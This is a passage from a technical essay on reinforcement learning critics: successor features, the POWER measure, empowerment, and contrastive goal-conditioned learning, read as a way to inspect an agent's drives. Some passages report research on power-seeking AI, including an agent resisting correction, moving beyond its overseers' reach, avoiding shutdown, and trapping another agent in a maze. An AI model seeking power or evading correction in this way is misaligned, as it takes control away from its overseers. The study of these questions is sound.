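Touati and Ollivier use the sum, a list of numbers that describes the reward function, as the task vector z. Suppose the data contain four equally common places, with B = (2,0) at the ore seam and (0,2) at the spring. A reward of 1 at the seam, 3 at the spring and 0 elsewhere gives z = ¼·1·(2,0) + ¼·3·(0,2) = (0.5,1.5). The agent then chooses the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z.

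If the factorization is exact, this policy is optimal, because F(s,a,z)·z is the policy's true value for z and the policy already takes the action that maximizes it. Finding such an F is circular because F predicts the behavior of policies that are defined by F. Training picks random task vectors and adjusts F and B until the predictions and the policies agree. It needs records of movement through the environment but no rewards from the later tasks.

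Task vectors can also be combined. To make the agent reach a target while avoiding certain places, Touati and Ollivier took B at the target and subtracted a multiple of B at each place to avoid. To send the agent to the nearer of two targets, they added the two B vectors. The optimal values for that task are not a weighted sum of the values for the separate targets, but the agent still succeeded because F changes with z.

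An exact factorization may need as many numbers in each list as there are pairs of states and actions. Shorter lists lose fine detail first. In a small four-room maze, agents with lists of 25 numbers often stopped right next to the goal, and the map of values was visibly sharper with lists of 75. This fits what Dubail and colleagues found, that the first few steps are the hardest part of the successor measure to compress.

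The theorem covers any bounded reward, but with lists of practical length, the restriction to weighted sums of features remains. Touati and colleagues showed that F amounts to the successor features of a rescaled version of B. Whether the features come from a person or from training, a list of d numbers gives exactly optimal policies only for a d-dimensional family of rewards.

### The best features for goals nobody has chosen yet

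*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) works out which d features are best when the goals are not known in advance. It considers three models of random goals, and the same features are best in all three, although the models seem to call for different ones. In the first model, every state-action pair gets its own random reward, positive or negative. In the second, the agent has to reach a single random target. In the third, a random number of rewards of random size and sign are scattered around the environment.

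For a given overall size of reward, the best features are the reward patterns that make the choice of action matter most. A reward that is equal everywhere is useless by this standard, because every action gains the same amount. The discount factor γ determines the scale of the patterns. The best features capture broad differences, such as those between the two ends of a building, when γ is close to 1, and the details that distinguish one immediate action from the next when γ is close to 0.

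For γ close to 1 and an environment without randomness, the best features are the largest eigenfunctions (the patterns that a linear operation stretches most) of

Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)*

Here Δ = I − γP, where P is the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under a reference policy. Expanding Δ⁻¹ gives I + γP + γ²P² + …, which is Dayan's table of discounted visits, counting the current step. The starred term is the same table for the process run backwards in time.

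The result holds for policies that stay close to the reference policy, with an error that shrinks as the penalty for straying grows. It is unclear how well it describes agents that depart far from their training data. Ollivier also gives no algorithm for learning the features. The analysis does show that a common measure of error, the average squared gap between the two sides of Bellman's equation, can mislead. In the first two models, this gap depends only on the number of independent features, so a well-chosen set scores no better than a badly chosen one.

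Ollivier's models also show that features can be useful for every goal even when value has no goal-independent component. In each model, the expected reward averaged over goals is the same for every state and action. Under the fixed reference policy, every state therefore has the same average value, and the goal-independent component is exactly zero. The features are still as useful as possible for unknown goals. Once the agent can choose a different policy for each goal, value averaged over goals differs between states, because some states leave the agent better placed to do so.

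### Zero-shot agents in 2026

A *zero-shot* agent can act on a new reward function without further training or planning. In 2023, Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with ten ways of learning features, on 13 tasks involving mazes and simulated walking and running. The forward-backward agents averaged 81% of the score of a standard algorithm trained on each task's rewards with the same data. The next best method, at 74%, used Laplacian eigenfunctions, which are smooth patterns over the map of possible moves. According to Ollivier, these two methods came closest of those compared to the theoretically best features.

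Later work has mostly tried to get good features more simply or to use them better. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained features only to predict the next state's features. This objective alone made the features of different states increasingly similar, which shrinks the set of rewards they can express. With a penalty that kept the features diverse, the method matched or beat more complex ones and worked on narrow datasets where earlier methods did poorly.

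There may be no design that is best in every case. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) traced the errors of three designs in a four-room maze with 104 states, small enough for them to compute every quantity exactly. Universal successor features lost accuracy when they turned the reward into weights. Forward-backward representations avoided that error but lost accuracy because short lists could not reproduce the successor measure. The total error was similar in all three designs.

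Di Ventura and colleagues also describe a 2026 method, one-step forward-backward learning, that returns to a fixed policy. It learns the successor measure only for the behavior recorded in the data, so its forecast is the same for every goal. It then improves on that behavior once for each new reward. The resulting policy is not guaranteed to be optimal, although it has done well in tests.

Turning a reward into weights is itself a weak point. The usual method is least squares, which picks the weights that best reproduce the reward across all the states in the data. When high rewards are rare, these weights can fit well overall but still predict the wrong rewards for the few important states. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, start from the least-squares weights and adjust them to widen the gap between the predicted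 rewards of good and bad states. They leave the forecasts and policies unchanged.

Average success across nine navigation and manipulation tasks rose for all five kinds of features tested. It went from 40.8% to 44.8% for forward-backward representations, from 32.6% to 45.3% for TD-JEPA (a 2026 method that learns the features and their successor features together), and from 31.1% to 39.1% for a third kind. A goal-conditioned agent using this third kind of features, and trained directly to reach goals, averaged 37.7%, though it did better on some of the manipulation tasks.

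Adding features doesn't fix the problem. In one maze, increasing the number of features from 50 to 500 cut the least-squares agent's success rate from 74.3% to 9.2%, while the agent with adjusted weights still succeeded 79.6% of the time. Much of the useful behavior was evidently in the network already, and least squares was selecting the wrong policy. The agents remain far from general. Even with the better weights, the forward-backward agent succeeded only 3.1% of the time when it had two cubes to manipulate.

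### What an inspector can read

These designs have clear advantages over an undivided critic for someone who wants to know what an agent values. The goal appears as an explicit list of weights, and an inspector can calculate the value of a policy for goals other than its own. The forecasts show what the agent expects to do as well as how much reward it expects. Suppose the agent's forecast under the water goal were (2,1.5) instead of (0,2). An ordinary critic would give only the value, 1.5. The successor features would also show that the agent expects to pick up 2 units of ore, which are worth nothing under this goal, and the well policy shows that it could have had more water. If the forecast were (2,2), the ore might just lie on the way to the well.

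Whether such a reading is reliable depends on how the engineers trained the network. Choosing actions requires only the value of each policy under its own goal. Touati and colleagues therefore trained their successor features to predict that value accurately, rather than each entry separately, and found that the agents did better. But for the ore goal, a forecast of (3,7) gives the same value as (3,1), so this training does not directly correct the figure for water, and values for other goals may be unreliable. Their forward-backward networks are less prone to this problem because the training also compares policies with goals other than their own.

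The weights can also mislead. Entries in a learned feature list have no labels like "ore", and, as in other factored critics, many different lists give the same values. Tu and colleagues adjust the weights to get better behavior, deliberately giving up some accuracy about the reward, and rescale them to a fixed length. The critic then predicts the reward that the weights describe, which differs in pattern and scale from the one the trainer specified. An inspector who ignored this could mistake the difference for a drive.

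The most serious limitation is that successor features cannot represent a reward outside the span of the features, which is one that no weighted sum of them can reproduce. Touati and Ollivier note that their method treats a reward uncorrelated with B as zero. Suppose the features count only ore and water, and the trainer starts rewarding timber. If timber never occurs in the same place as ore or water, the weights are (0,0) and every state has a value of zero. If some of the trees grow beside springs, water gets a positive weight, and the agent appears to have the goal of finding water. A habit of gathering timber would be just as hard to detect, because the successor features have no entry for timber. The only trace would be the ore and water that the agent failed to collect while it was among the trees.

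## The average value of a state for an agent with no drive

An agent with no drive still values some states more than others on average, and successor features show where that average comes from. Suppose the goal weights w come at random from the goal distribution, and ψ(s,w) holds the successor features of the agent's policy for w. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two numbers rise and fall together. Applying this to each feature and adding up the results gives

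E[ψ(s,w)·w] = E[ψ(s,w)]·E[w] + tr Cov(ψ(s,w), w)

The trace, tr, adds up one covariance per feature, between the agent's total for that feature and the goal's weight on it.

The product of averages reflects what the goals reward in common. If most goals reward ore, E[w] has a positive entry for ore, and this term is high for a state near a rich seam. The covariance measures the value of being able to adapt to the goal. It is high when the agent can gather a lot of ore under goals that reward ore and leave it alone under goals that penalize it.

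The mining and well policies from the earlier example illustrate the difference. Suppose there are four equally common goals, two that reward ore or water and two that penalize them.

| | Ore, (1,0) | Water, (0,1) | No ore, (−1,0) | No water, (0,−1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining policy, (3,1) | 3 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Well policy, (0,2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

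Either policy alone averages 0 because every reward has a matching penalty. An agent that picks the better policy for each goal averages 1. The average goal weights are (0,0), so all of this value comes from the covariance. Ore contributes 0.75 and water contributes 0.25.

If a tunnel collapses and only the well policy remains, the average value falls from 1 to 0. In a table with just these two states, the goal-independent component would be +0.5 with the tunnel open and −0.5 with it collapsed. Yet the goals don't reward ore on average, and the agent never touches ore when the goal penalizes it.

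Without the two penalizing goals, the covariance is still 1, but the average weights are now nonzero, at (½,½). Their dot product with the average totals, (1.5,1.5), adds 1.5. The sum is 2.5, which matches the average calculated earlier from the agent's values for ore and water.

The covariance can't be negative for an agent that always picks its best available policy. If it were, the agent would do better by ignoring its goal and behaving as it would under another goal picked at random. But an agent with a drive to collect ore might mine under all four goals. Its totals would then be the same for every goal, so its covariance would be 0 and it would earn 0 on average, while the agent with no drive earns 1. A drive therefore lowers the average reward an agent earns, even if its critic's average value is higher because it includes an excess, meaning value beyond the reward that follows.

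### Average optimal value and POWER

Turner and colleagues in effect use one feature for each state, which is the most detailed set of features possible. The successor features are then discounted visit counts, and the weights are the rewards in each state. The average on the left of the equation becomes the *average optimal value* of s, which is the value of s under the best policy for each reward function, averaged over reward functions.

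They wanted a measure of power, which they understand as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Average optimal value has two flaws for that purpose. It includes the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent can't control, and it tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Their measure, *POWER*, removes the first reward and rescales the rest:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

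Here V*(s) is the optimal value of s for a given reward function R, and E averages over reward functions. Rearranging gives

average optimal value of s = γ/(1 − γ) × POWER(s) + mean reward in s

Subtracting the average over all states and goals turns the left side into the goal-independent component. So if an agent acts optimally under every goal and its critic makes no errors, the goal-independent component equals a rescaled POWER plus the state's average reward across goals, minus a constant.

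Turner and colleagues illustrate POWER with a small environment in which every state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The values below are for γ = 0.9.

| What the agent can do from the state | POWER | Average optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but stay there forever | 1/2 | 5.0 |
| Stay, or alternate with a neighboring state | 0.59 | 5.8 |
| Stay, or move to a neighboring state and stay there | 2/3 | 6.5 |

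A single random reward averages 1/2, and the larger of two random rewards averages 2/3. In the middle row, the agent can't stay in the neighboring state, so it collects a high reward there only every other step.

The mean reward across goals is the same everywhere, so it contributes 5.0 to every row. The extra 1.5 in the last row comes entirely from the covariance, because the agent goes to the better state under each reward function.

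For a far-sighted agent, losing options matters most when it can't get them back. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states are one step apart in both directions and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. By the identity above, their average optimal values then differ by at most γ, apart from any difference in mean reward. The gap between the inescapable dead end and the state with two lasting options has no such limit, and rises from 1.5 at γ = 0.9 to 16.5 at γ = 0.99. Picking up a wrench that hangs within reach should therefore add little to the shared value of a robot's state, but dropping it down a drain could reduce that value a lot.

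A shared term doesn't require tools or irreversible choices. In a corridor of five cells, with the goal equally likely to be in any of them, the average distance to the goal is 1.2 steps from the middle, 1.4 from the cells beside it and 2 from either end. If each step costs 1, the goal-independent component is +0.4 in the middle, +0.2 beside it and −0.4 at the ends. These differences come from position alone, which probably also explains the factor that separated the inside of rooms from their corners in the four-room maze.

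### Waiting for a goal

Once an agent with no drive knows its goal, these averages don't affect what it does. If the goal is the left end of the corridor, it walks there without lingering in the middle. Before it knows the goal, though, the middle is the best place to wait.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, prove a general version of this. A person knows the true reward function and reveals it to the agent at a random step t. Until then, the agent knows only how likely each reward function is, and nothing it does can hasten the reveal or give it a clue. After the reveal, it should follow the best policy for the true reward function. Before the reveal, it should maximize

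(1 − γ) E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^t R̄(s_t)] + E[γ^(t+1) POWER(s_t)]

R̄(s) is the mean reward in state s. The first part is the reward the agent can expect while it waits, and the second is its POWER at the reveal, discounted for the delay. The theorem follows from the identity above, because the average optimal value at the reveal consists of the mean reward in that state and its POWER.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent has to choose between two places to wait until its goal is revealed. The first is an inescapable dead end with a mean reward of 0.6, so its POWER is also 0.6, and waiting there is worth 0.6 whenever the reveal comes. The second is the state with two lasting options, which has a mean reward of 0.5 and POWER of 2/3. Waiting there is worth 0.609 if the reveal comes at step 3, counting from 0, and 0.598 if it comes at step 4. The agent should therefore keep its options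 open only if it will learn its goal by step 3.

When the mean reward is the same everywhere, the agent should simply maximize its expected discounted POWER. When POWER is the same everywhere, or the reveal never comes, it should maximize the mean reward. If the reveal has a fixed chance p of coming at each step, the agent should act as though its reward in each state were

(1 − p) × mean reward + p × average optimal value

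with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. In this case, the goal-independent component enters directly into what the agent should pursue, and p determines how much it counts.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli compare such an agent to an Uber driver between customers, who benefits from waiting where many likely customers are close by, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders. Someone who watched only the waiting period would see the same behavior under every goal, since the goal can't influence the agent before the agent learns it. That behavior helps with the goals the agent is likely to get, so it is not a drive. It would become one if the driver kept waiting there after a customer had called from somewhere else.

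The same paper warns against simply telling an agent to maximize its POWER. If people share the environment, the agent may stop them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its present objective. It might also wander so far away that nobody can easily reach it to correct it.

The theorem is related to a practical method called *attainable utility preservation*, which is meant to stop agents from causing harmful side effects. It reduces the reward for an action according to how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. In earlier experiments, agents with random auxiliary goals avoided irreversible changes. But the method penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, whereas a solution to the delayed-goal problem gives the agent credit for gains. Both would discourage an agent from pushing a crate into a corner where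 it can never get it out, but they may differ on whether it should pick up a master key.

### POWER in mazes

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, estimated POWER in several grid mazes. He drew random reward functions that gave each cell an independent reward between 0 and 1, found the best policy for each function, and averaged the values. Gladstone AI later released the software as POWERplay, a toolkit for reproducing the original figures and running new experiments.

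With γ = 0.01, the agent looks barely one step ahead. POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was about the same at every junction. An agent that considers only its next step has two choices at a dead end, to stay or go back, and the better of two random rewards averages 2/3. In a corridor it has three choices, and the best reward averages 3/4. At a three-way junction it has four, and the best averages 4/5.

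With γ = 0.99, POWER concentrated in a few cells near the center of the maze. A junction near the edge has as many exits as one near the center, but a far-sighted agent there may need at least 10 steps to reach the best cell, compared with at most 7 from the center. The same shift occurred in an irregular grid of 220 cells. Two agents trained in the same maze with different discount factors should therefore have different goal-independent components, even if neither has a drive.

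Harris extended POWER to pairs of agents and found that those with unrelated goals tended to compete over which states were useful, unless the experimenters aligned their goals. In one maze, a far-sighted agent valued the option of trapping the other in a dead-end corridor, but using it would have meant standing at the corridor's mouth and giving up other options, which the agent preferred to keep. Harris regards the results as direct evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis. They support the claim that some states would help with many goals. But the experiments used optimal policies for randomly chosen rewards, so they provide little evidence about what a network would learn in training.

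Average value also poorly predicts where an agent ends up. When a reader asked about an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, Harris suggested that it would first accumulate POWER and then use it up, since turning everything into paperclips leaves nothing for any other goal. Harris called this hypothetical and proposed plotting an agent's POWER along its route to see whether it rises and then falls. In the five-cell corridor, an agent that starts at the right end and has the left end as its goal passes through the middle but doesn't stay there.

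### Counting options without goals

*Empowerment* is an older measure of an agent's influence that doesn't depend on rewards. It is the greatest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the state n steps later, or roughly how much the actions can reveal about the outcome. In an environment without randomness, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps.

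Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment alternates between two values depending on whether n is odd or even. Empowerment can also fail to reflect whether an early choice restricts later ones. For example, an agent might be able to reach equally many states at every horizon in two environments, but choose an early reward and a later one independently only in the first. Empowerment is the same in both, but POWER tends to be higher in the first.

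*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) connects a version of empowerment to average reward. The researchers wanted an assistant that could help a person without working out the person's goal. They define *effective empowerment* as the discounted sum, over time, of the mutual information between the person's present action and a later state. They calculate it for the policies that the person and the assistant actually follow, rather than for the best possible ones. Under their assumptions,

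√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

The average is taken over the person's possible reward functions, β measures how strongly the person favors better actions, and e is about 2.72. For a given β, quadrupling effective empowerment doubles the guaranteed minimum of the average reward. The result requires γ to be close to 1, every state to be reachable, and the possible rewards to be spread uniformly over the states. It gives only a lower limit, so a person with little empowerment may still earn a high reward.

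The researchers tested their assistant in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner. In a cramped kitchen, the pair averaged 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer the partner's reward. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they averaged 8.4, compared with 6.0 for both alternatives. So an assistant can be useful by increasing someone's influence, although the experiments involved no real people.

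The paper also gives a case where this would go wrong. A family with a child has fewer choices about where to go on vacation, but an assistant shouldn't try to keep people from having children. Having more options is better on average over goals, but it can be worse for the goal a person has.

### Whose goals go into the average?

POWER changes with the goal distribution, as the shared value of the wrench does. If every goal rewards only the inescapable dead end, that state has the most POWER.

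Turner and colleagues respond by considering every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose one state offers copies of all the options available from another, plus some more. Whenever a reward function favors the state with fewer options, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces a reward function that favors the state with more. The state with fewer options therefore can't be favored under more than half of the shuffles. In Pac-Man, being caught leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. For most shuffles of any reward function, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should stay alive.

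This argument counts every shuffle equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are more likely than others in practice, because designers try to choose good reward functions. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they find that in a new situation such an agent is still likely to avoid being shut down.

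Uncertainty about the distribution is less of a problem for someone measuring a goal-conditioned agent, because the trainer has a record of the goals and how often each occurred.

The average value of a state also depends on how the goals assign rewards. Trainers usually reward features, such as dots eaten or ore collected, rather than giving each state its own arbitrary reward. Suppose an agent must choose between a left door that leads to two rooms with ore and a right door that leads to one room with ore and one with water, and it has to stay in whichever room it enters. If each room has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1, the better room behind either door gives an average reward of 2/3 per step. If the goals instead put independent random weights, also uniform between 0 and 1, on ore and water, both rooms on the left always have the same reward, so the average there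 falls to 1/2, while the average on the right is still 2/3.

If the weights lie between −1 and 0, so that every goal penalizes both substances, the average values are −1/2 on the left and −1/3 on the right. An empty room with no exit would average 0, making it the best place to be. The number of rooms an agent can reach is therefore a poor guide to shared value unless the goals distinguish between the rooms and reward some of what they contain.

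Even with an agreed distribution over goals, the state with the higher average value isn't necessarily the one most goals favor. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads towards three lasting outcomes and has POWER of 3/4, while another leads more directly to two of the three and has POWER of 2/3. The first action is best only if the third outcome has the highest reward, which happens for one reward function in three. For the rest, the second action is better because it reaches the best outcome more directly, so an observer who predicted the agent's choice from the goal-independent component would be wrong.

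Tarsney's doubts about ranking options by power rest on a mathematical proof. The framework treats an agent's position as a set of *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, no goal does worse in the first position and some do better. Survival is nearly an example, since a living agent can usually get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing. But most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others.

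The proof that no ranking covers every case uses two positions, A and B, with four possible outcomes. In A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with three good outcomes and one bad one, gets a good outcome with probability 1 in A and 5/6 in B. An agent that is hard to please, with only one good outcome, gets it with probability 1/3 in A and 1/2 in B.

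Shuffling the outcomes doesn't help here because they are interchangeable in both A and B. If half the goals are easy to satisfy and half are hard to satisfy, the two positions have the same average value, 2/3, and any other mix gives one of them a higher average. POWER can rank A and B for a given mix, so Tarsney's result is no objection to calculating an average for a trained agent on stated goals. But it undermines the idea that one such average measures a position's power for agents in general.

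Tarsney makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power. Being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would appeal to agents with almost any goal, unless it had serious drawbacks or they already expected to do very well without it. Much weaker predictions follow from the argument in a world where many agents compete and seeking power is risky. Thorstad makes a related point about degree, noting that most people want to be paid and very few want to control the world. We can't tell from the average value of having money how much harm an agent would accept to get more of it.

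All these calculations assume that the agent finds the best policy for each goal, but trained agents often don't. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a version of POWER that uses the policies an agent would actually follow.

In their example, a left turn leads to two final states. A right turn leads to three, but reaching two of them requires finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. With independent random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows only the easy routes averages 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right. Once it has learned all the routes, its shared value for a right turn rises to 3/4 and overtakes the left, although the environment and the goals are the same and it has acquired no drive. A critic's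 average for a trained agent should therefore be compared with the returns that agent gets under each goal, rather than with POWER for a perfect agent, which could be quite different.

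## Shared terms produced by the loss or the network design

A critic's averages can differ from the agent's returns even when the agent has no drive. Some training methods leave part of the critic undetermined, and that part can look like value shared by every goal. The clearest example is contrastive reinforcement learning, now a common way to train goal-conditioned agents.

### Learning values from real and random futures

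*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains critics without a reward function. The critic assigns a score, f(s,a,g), to a state s and action a from the agent's records, paired with another recorded state g. Training raises the score when g is a state the agent reached some time after taking action a in state s, and lowers it when g is picked at random from the records.

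With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best critic is

f(s,a,g) = log [ p(g|s,a) / p(g) ]

Here p(g|s,a) is the probability of finding the agent at g at a random later time, with long delays less likely than short ones, and p(g) is how common g is in the records. If the reward at each step is (1 − γ) times the probability of being at the goal next, p(g|s,a) equals the value Q. For a given goal, actions with higher scores therefore have higher values, and the actor learns to choose the action with the highest score. In one test, only this method, of those compared, got a simulated robot arm to move an object from one bin to another.

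The records mix attempts at many goals, so p(g|s,a) describes the agent's average behavior rather than its behavior when its goal is g. That removes the benefit of adapting to the goal, which can supply much of an agent's average value. The probabilities of all possible futures add up to 1, so averaging the ratio p(g|s,a)/p(g) over the places in the records gives exactly 1 for every state and action, and the ratio's goal-independent component is zero. The average of the scores does vary, because they are logarithms. It is highest where the agent's likely futures most resemble the records as a whole, but the states and actions with the highest average aren't necessarily useful.

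### An offset that the loss leaves free

The formula above holds for a binary loss, which treats each combination as a separate yes-or-no question. Many researchers prefer a loss called InfoNCE, which puts the real future g among several random ones and trains the critic to pick it out:

loss = −log [ exp f(s,a,g) / Σⱼ exp f(s,a,gⱼ) ]

Adding the same number to every score for one state and action multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. The best critic is therefore

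f(s,a,g) = log [ p(g|s,a) / (p(g) c(s,a)) ]

where c(s,a) can be any positive function. (It has no connection with the interaction c(s,g).) Eysenbach and colleagues warn that the action with the highest score may then not be the one most likely to reach the goal.

Suppose a robot in a hallway can turn left or right, and its records contain the bench and the storeroom equally often. After a left turn, it is later at the bench with probability 0.8 and at the storeroom with probability 0.2. After a right turn, the probabilities are reversed. The last row of the table adds an offset of 2 to the scores for turning right, which InfoNCE permits.

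| | Bench | Storeroom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.47 | −0.92 | −0.22 |
| Right, no offset | −0.92 | 0.47 | −0.22 |
| Right, offset of 2 | 1.08 | 2.47 | 1.78 |

With the offset, turning right scores higher for both goals, although turning left is four times as likely to lead to the bench. The offset changes the goal-independent component from zero for both turns to −1 for left and +1 for right, and this component now accounts for about two-thirds of the variance among the four scores.

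This shared term doesn't show that turning right is useful, and nothing in training favored that action. But an actor trained on these scores would turn right even when its goal was the bench, so an accident in the critic could give the actor a habit that doesn't serve its goal. An offset that depends only on the state wouldn't cause such a habit, because the actor compares actions within one state. It would still show up in the state's average effect, a(s), where an inspector might mistake it for a strong preference.

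### Limiting the offset

Eysenbach and colleagues add a penalty to InfoNCE, the square of log Σⱼ exp f(s,a,gⱼ) over a batch of random goals. If the batch contains the bench and the storeroom once each, the log-sum-exp is 0.69 for turning left and 2.69 for turning right with the offset, so the penalties are 0.48 and 7.25. Both penalties fall to zero when turning left scores −0.22 for the bench and −1.61 for the storeroom, and turning right scores the reverse. With these scores, left is again the better way to the bench.

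The penalty had a weight of only 0.01. That can be enough because changing the offset doesn't change the InfoNCE loss, but the correction is approximate. If an action leads mainly to places that are rare in the records, most batches won't include them, and the penalty will tend to leave that action's scores too high.

An inspector can also measure the offset in a trained critic. Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach (2023) show in *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* that, for an optimal critic, the average of exp f(s,a,g) over random goals is 1/c(s,a). In the example, this average is 1 for left and 7.39 for right. The logarithm of 7.39 is 2, so the inspector subtracts 2 from the critic's scores for right.

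Another remedy is to reverse the comparison. Backward InfoNCE fixes the goal and trains the critic to pick out the state and action that actually led to it. In the hallway, a correct critic would give an 80% chance that a visit to the bench followed a left turn. The offset would lower this to 35% and raise the loss. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) notes that this version leaves undetermined only a term that depends on the goal, which can't change the ranking of actions. A symmetrized loss adds the two directions together and leaves only a single constant undetermined.

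Current implementations often combine these remedies. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024) describe JaxGCRL, a widely used codebase, in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*. Most of their experiments use symmetrized InfoNCE with the log-sum-exp penalty at a weight of 0.1. They call the penalty essential because InfoNCE performs much worse without it. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same code and uses the backward loss with the penalty.

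*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) reports that the contrastive agent in OGBench, a standard set of test tasks, uses the binary loss instead. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this loss sets the best score separately for each state, action and goal, so it leaves no free offset. However, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found the binary loss among the least effective of the ten losses they compared.

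An offset as large as the one in the hallway is therefore unlikely in a well-maintained current system. The training code is still worth checking, since a paper's equations may not show whether a system has such an offset. For example, *ViSA* (Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues, 2026) includes the arbitrary c(s,a) in its formula for the best critic and then treats that critic as the value function.

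### When the loss removes a real shared term

Contrastive training can also hide value that really is shared. If a robot falls over and its attempt ends, it can't reach any goal afterwards. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, call the discounted share of the future that remains before such a failure the *survival mass*, Z(s,a). The true value is

Q(s,a,g) = Z(s,a) × p(g|s,a, no failure yet)

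Z doesn't depend on the goal, so log Q contains log Z as a term that is the same for every goal. Ordinary contrastive training discards Z because it samples only the states before the failure and treats their probabilities as adding up to 1. Two actions with similar destinations can then get similar scores even if one of them usually ends in a fall.

Li and colleagues trained a small extra network to estimate Z and added its logarithm to the score the actor maximizes. In one ablation, a simulated humanoid's average time at its goal rose from 13.8 to 288.7 steps in attempts of up to 1,000 steps. The full method, which also corrects how the critic weights short attempts, increased time at the goal on all 12 tasks. So even if a contrastive critic has no shared term, the agent's situation may still have value common to all goals.

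### The successor distance

Contrastive scores also contain offsets that depend on the goal. Suppose 50% of the records show the storeroom and 1% show the attic. If p(g|s,a) from the front door is 0.1 for both, the storeroom scores −1.61 and the attic scores 2.30. The scores differ only because the attic is rarer in the records.

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, remove this effect by subtracting the score from the one that the goal would get if the agent were already there:

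d(s,a,g) = f(g,a,g) − f(s,a,g) = log [ p(g|g) / p(g|s,a) ]

Here p(g|g) is the discounted probability of being at the goal for an agent that starts there. If p(g|g) is 0.5 for both rooms, each room is at a distance of log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 from the door. When movement is certain and the agent can wait at its goal, this *successor distance* is proportional to the number of steps.

It also obeys the *triangle inequality*, which means that the distance from s to g is never greater than the distance from s to some other state w plus the distance from w to g. The reason is that going through w is only one way to reach g. For a fixed policy,

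p(g|s) ≥ p(w|s) p(g|w) / p(w|w)

where dividing by p(w|w) corrects for time spent at w. Taking logarithms, subtracting log p(g|g) from both sides and reversing the signs gives the triangle inequality. Myers and colleagues define the distance with the best policy for each goal and prove that the inequality holds even when actions have random results.

The triangle inequality lets an agent combine routes it has only seen separately. Myers and colleagues trained a critic of the form c(g) − d(s,a,g), using a network for d whose design guarantees the inequality, and then discarded c(g). In the largest of three ant-robot mazes with diverse data, the agent succeeded 74.5% of the time, compared with 54.1% for ordinary contrastive learning.

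The subtraction cancels p(g), any other term that depends only on the goal, and any constant. These terms could not have affected a(s), because the additive split assigns them to the goal's average effect or the overall average. The subtraction doesn't cancel c(s,a), which generally differs between the present state and the goal. Myers and colleagues avoid that offset by using the symmetrized loss.

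The triangle inequality doesn't rule out a state offset either. If each state s is assigned any number k(s), the altered distance d(s,g) + k(g) − k(s) still obeys the inequality, because the k for an intermediate state cancels. Suppose a corridor has three cells, each one step from the next, with k equal to 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The distance from the left end to the right end becomes 3, and the distance back becomes 1. The right end's average distance to the three cells falls from 1 to 0.5, so it now appears more central than the middle cell, whose average is still 0.67. All the altered distances are positive or zero, so a network of this kind could represent them. *NFTR* (2026) points out that such networks satisfy the inequality even before training, so passing that test is no evidence of accuracy.

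An accurate distance may still describe the wrong policy. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that contrastive learning recovers distances for the behavior in the data rather than for the best behavior. If the agents in the data often take a detour from some state, that state can look far from every goal, even though a capable agent could reach those goals quickly.

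### Biases, rescaling and ignored goals

Other designs can produce a shared term without a contrastive loss. A neural network's last layer usually adds a learned constant, called a bias, to each output. If the critic has a single output, the bias shifts all values equally. If it has one output per action, each action gets its own bias, and a bias that starts high may stay high if the agent seldom tries that action. That action would then have an advantage that stays about the same across unrelated states and goals, and the advantage may be present before training.

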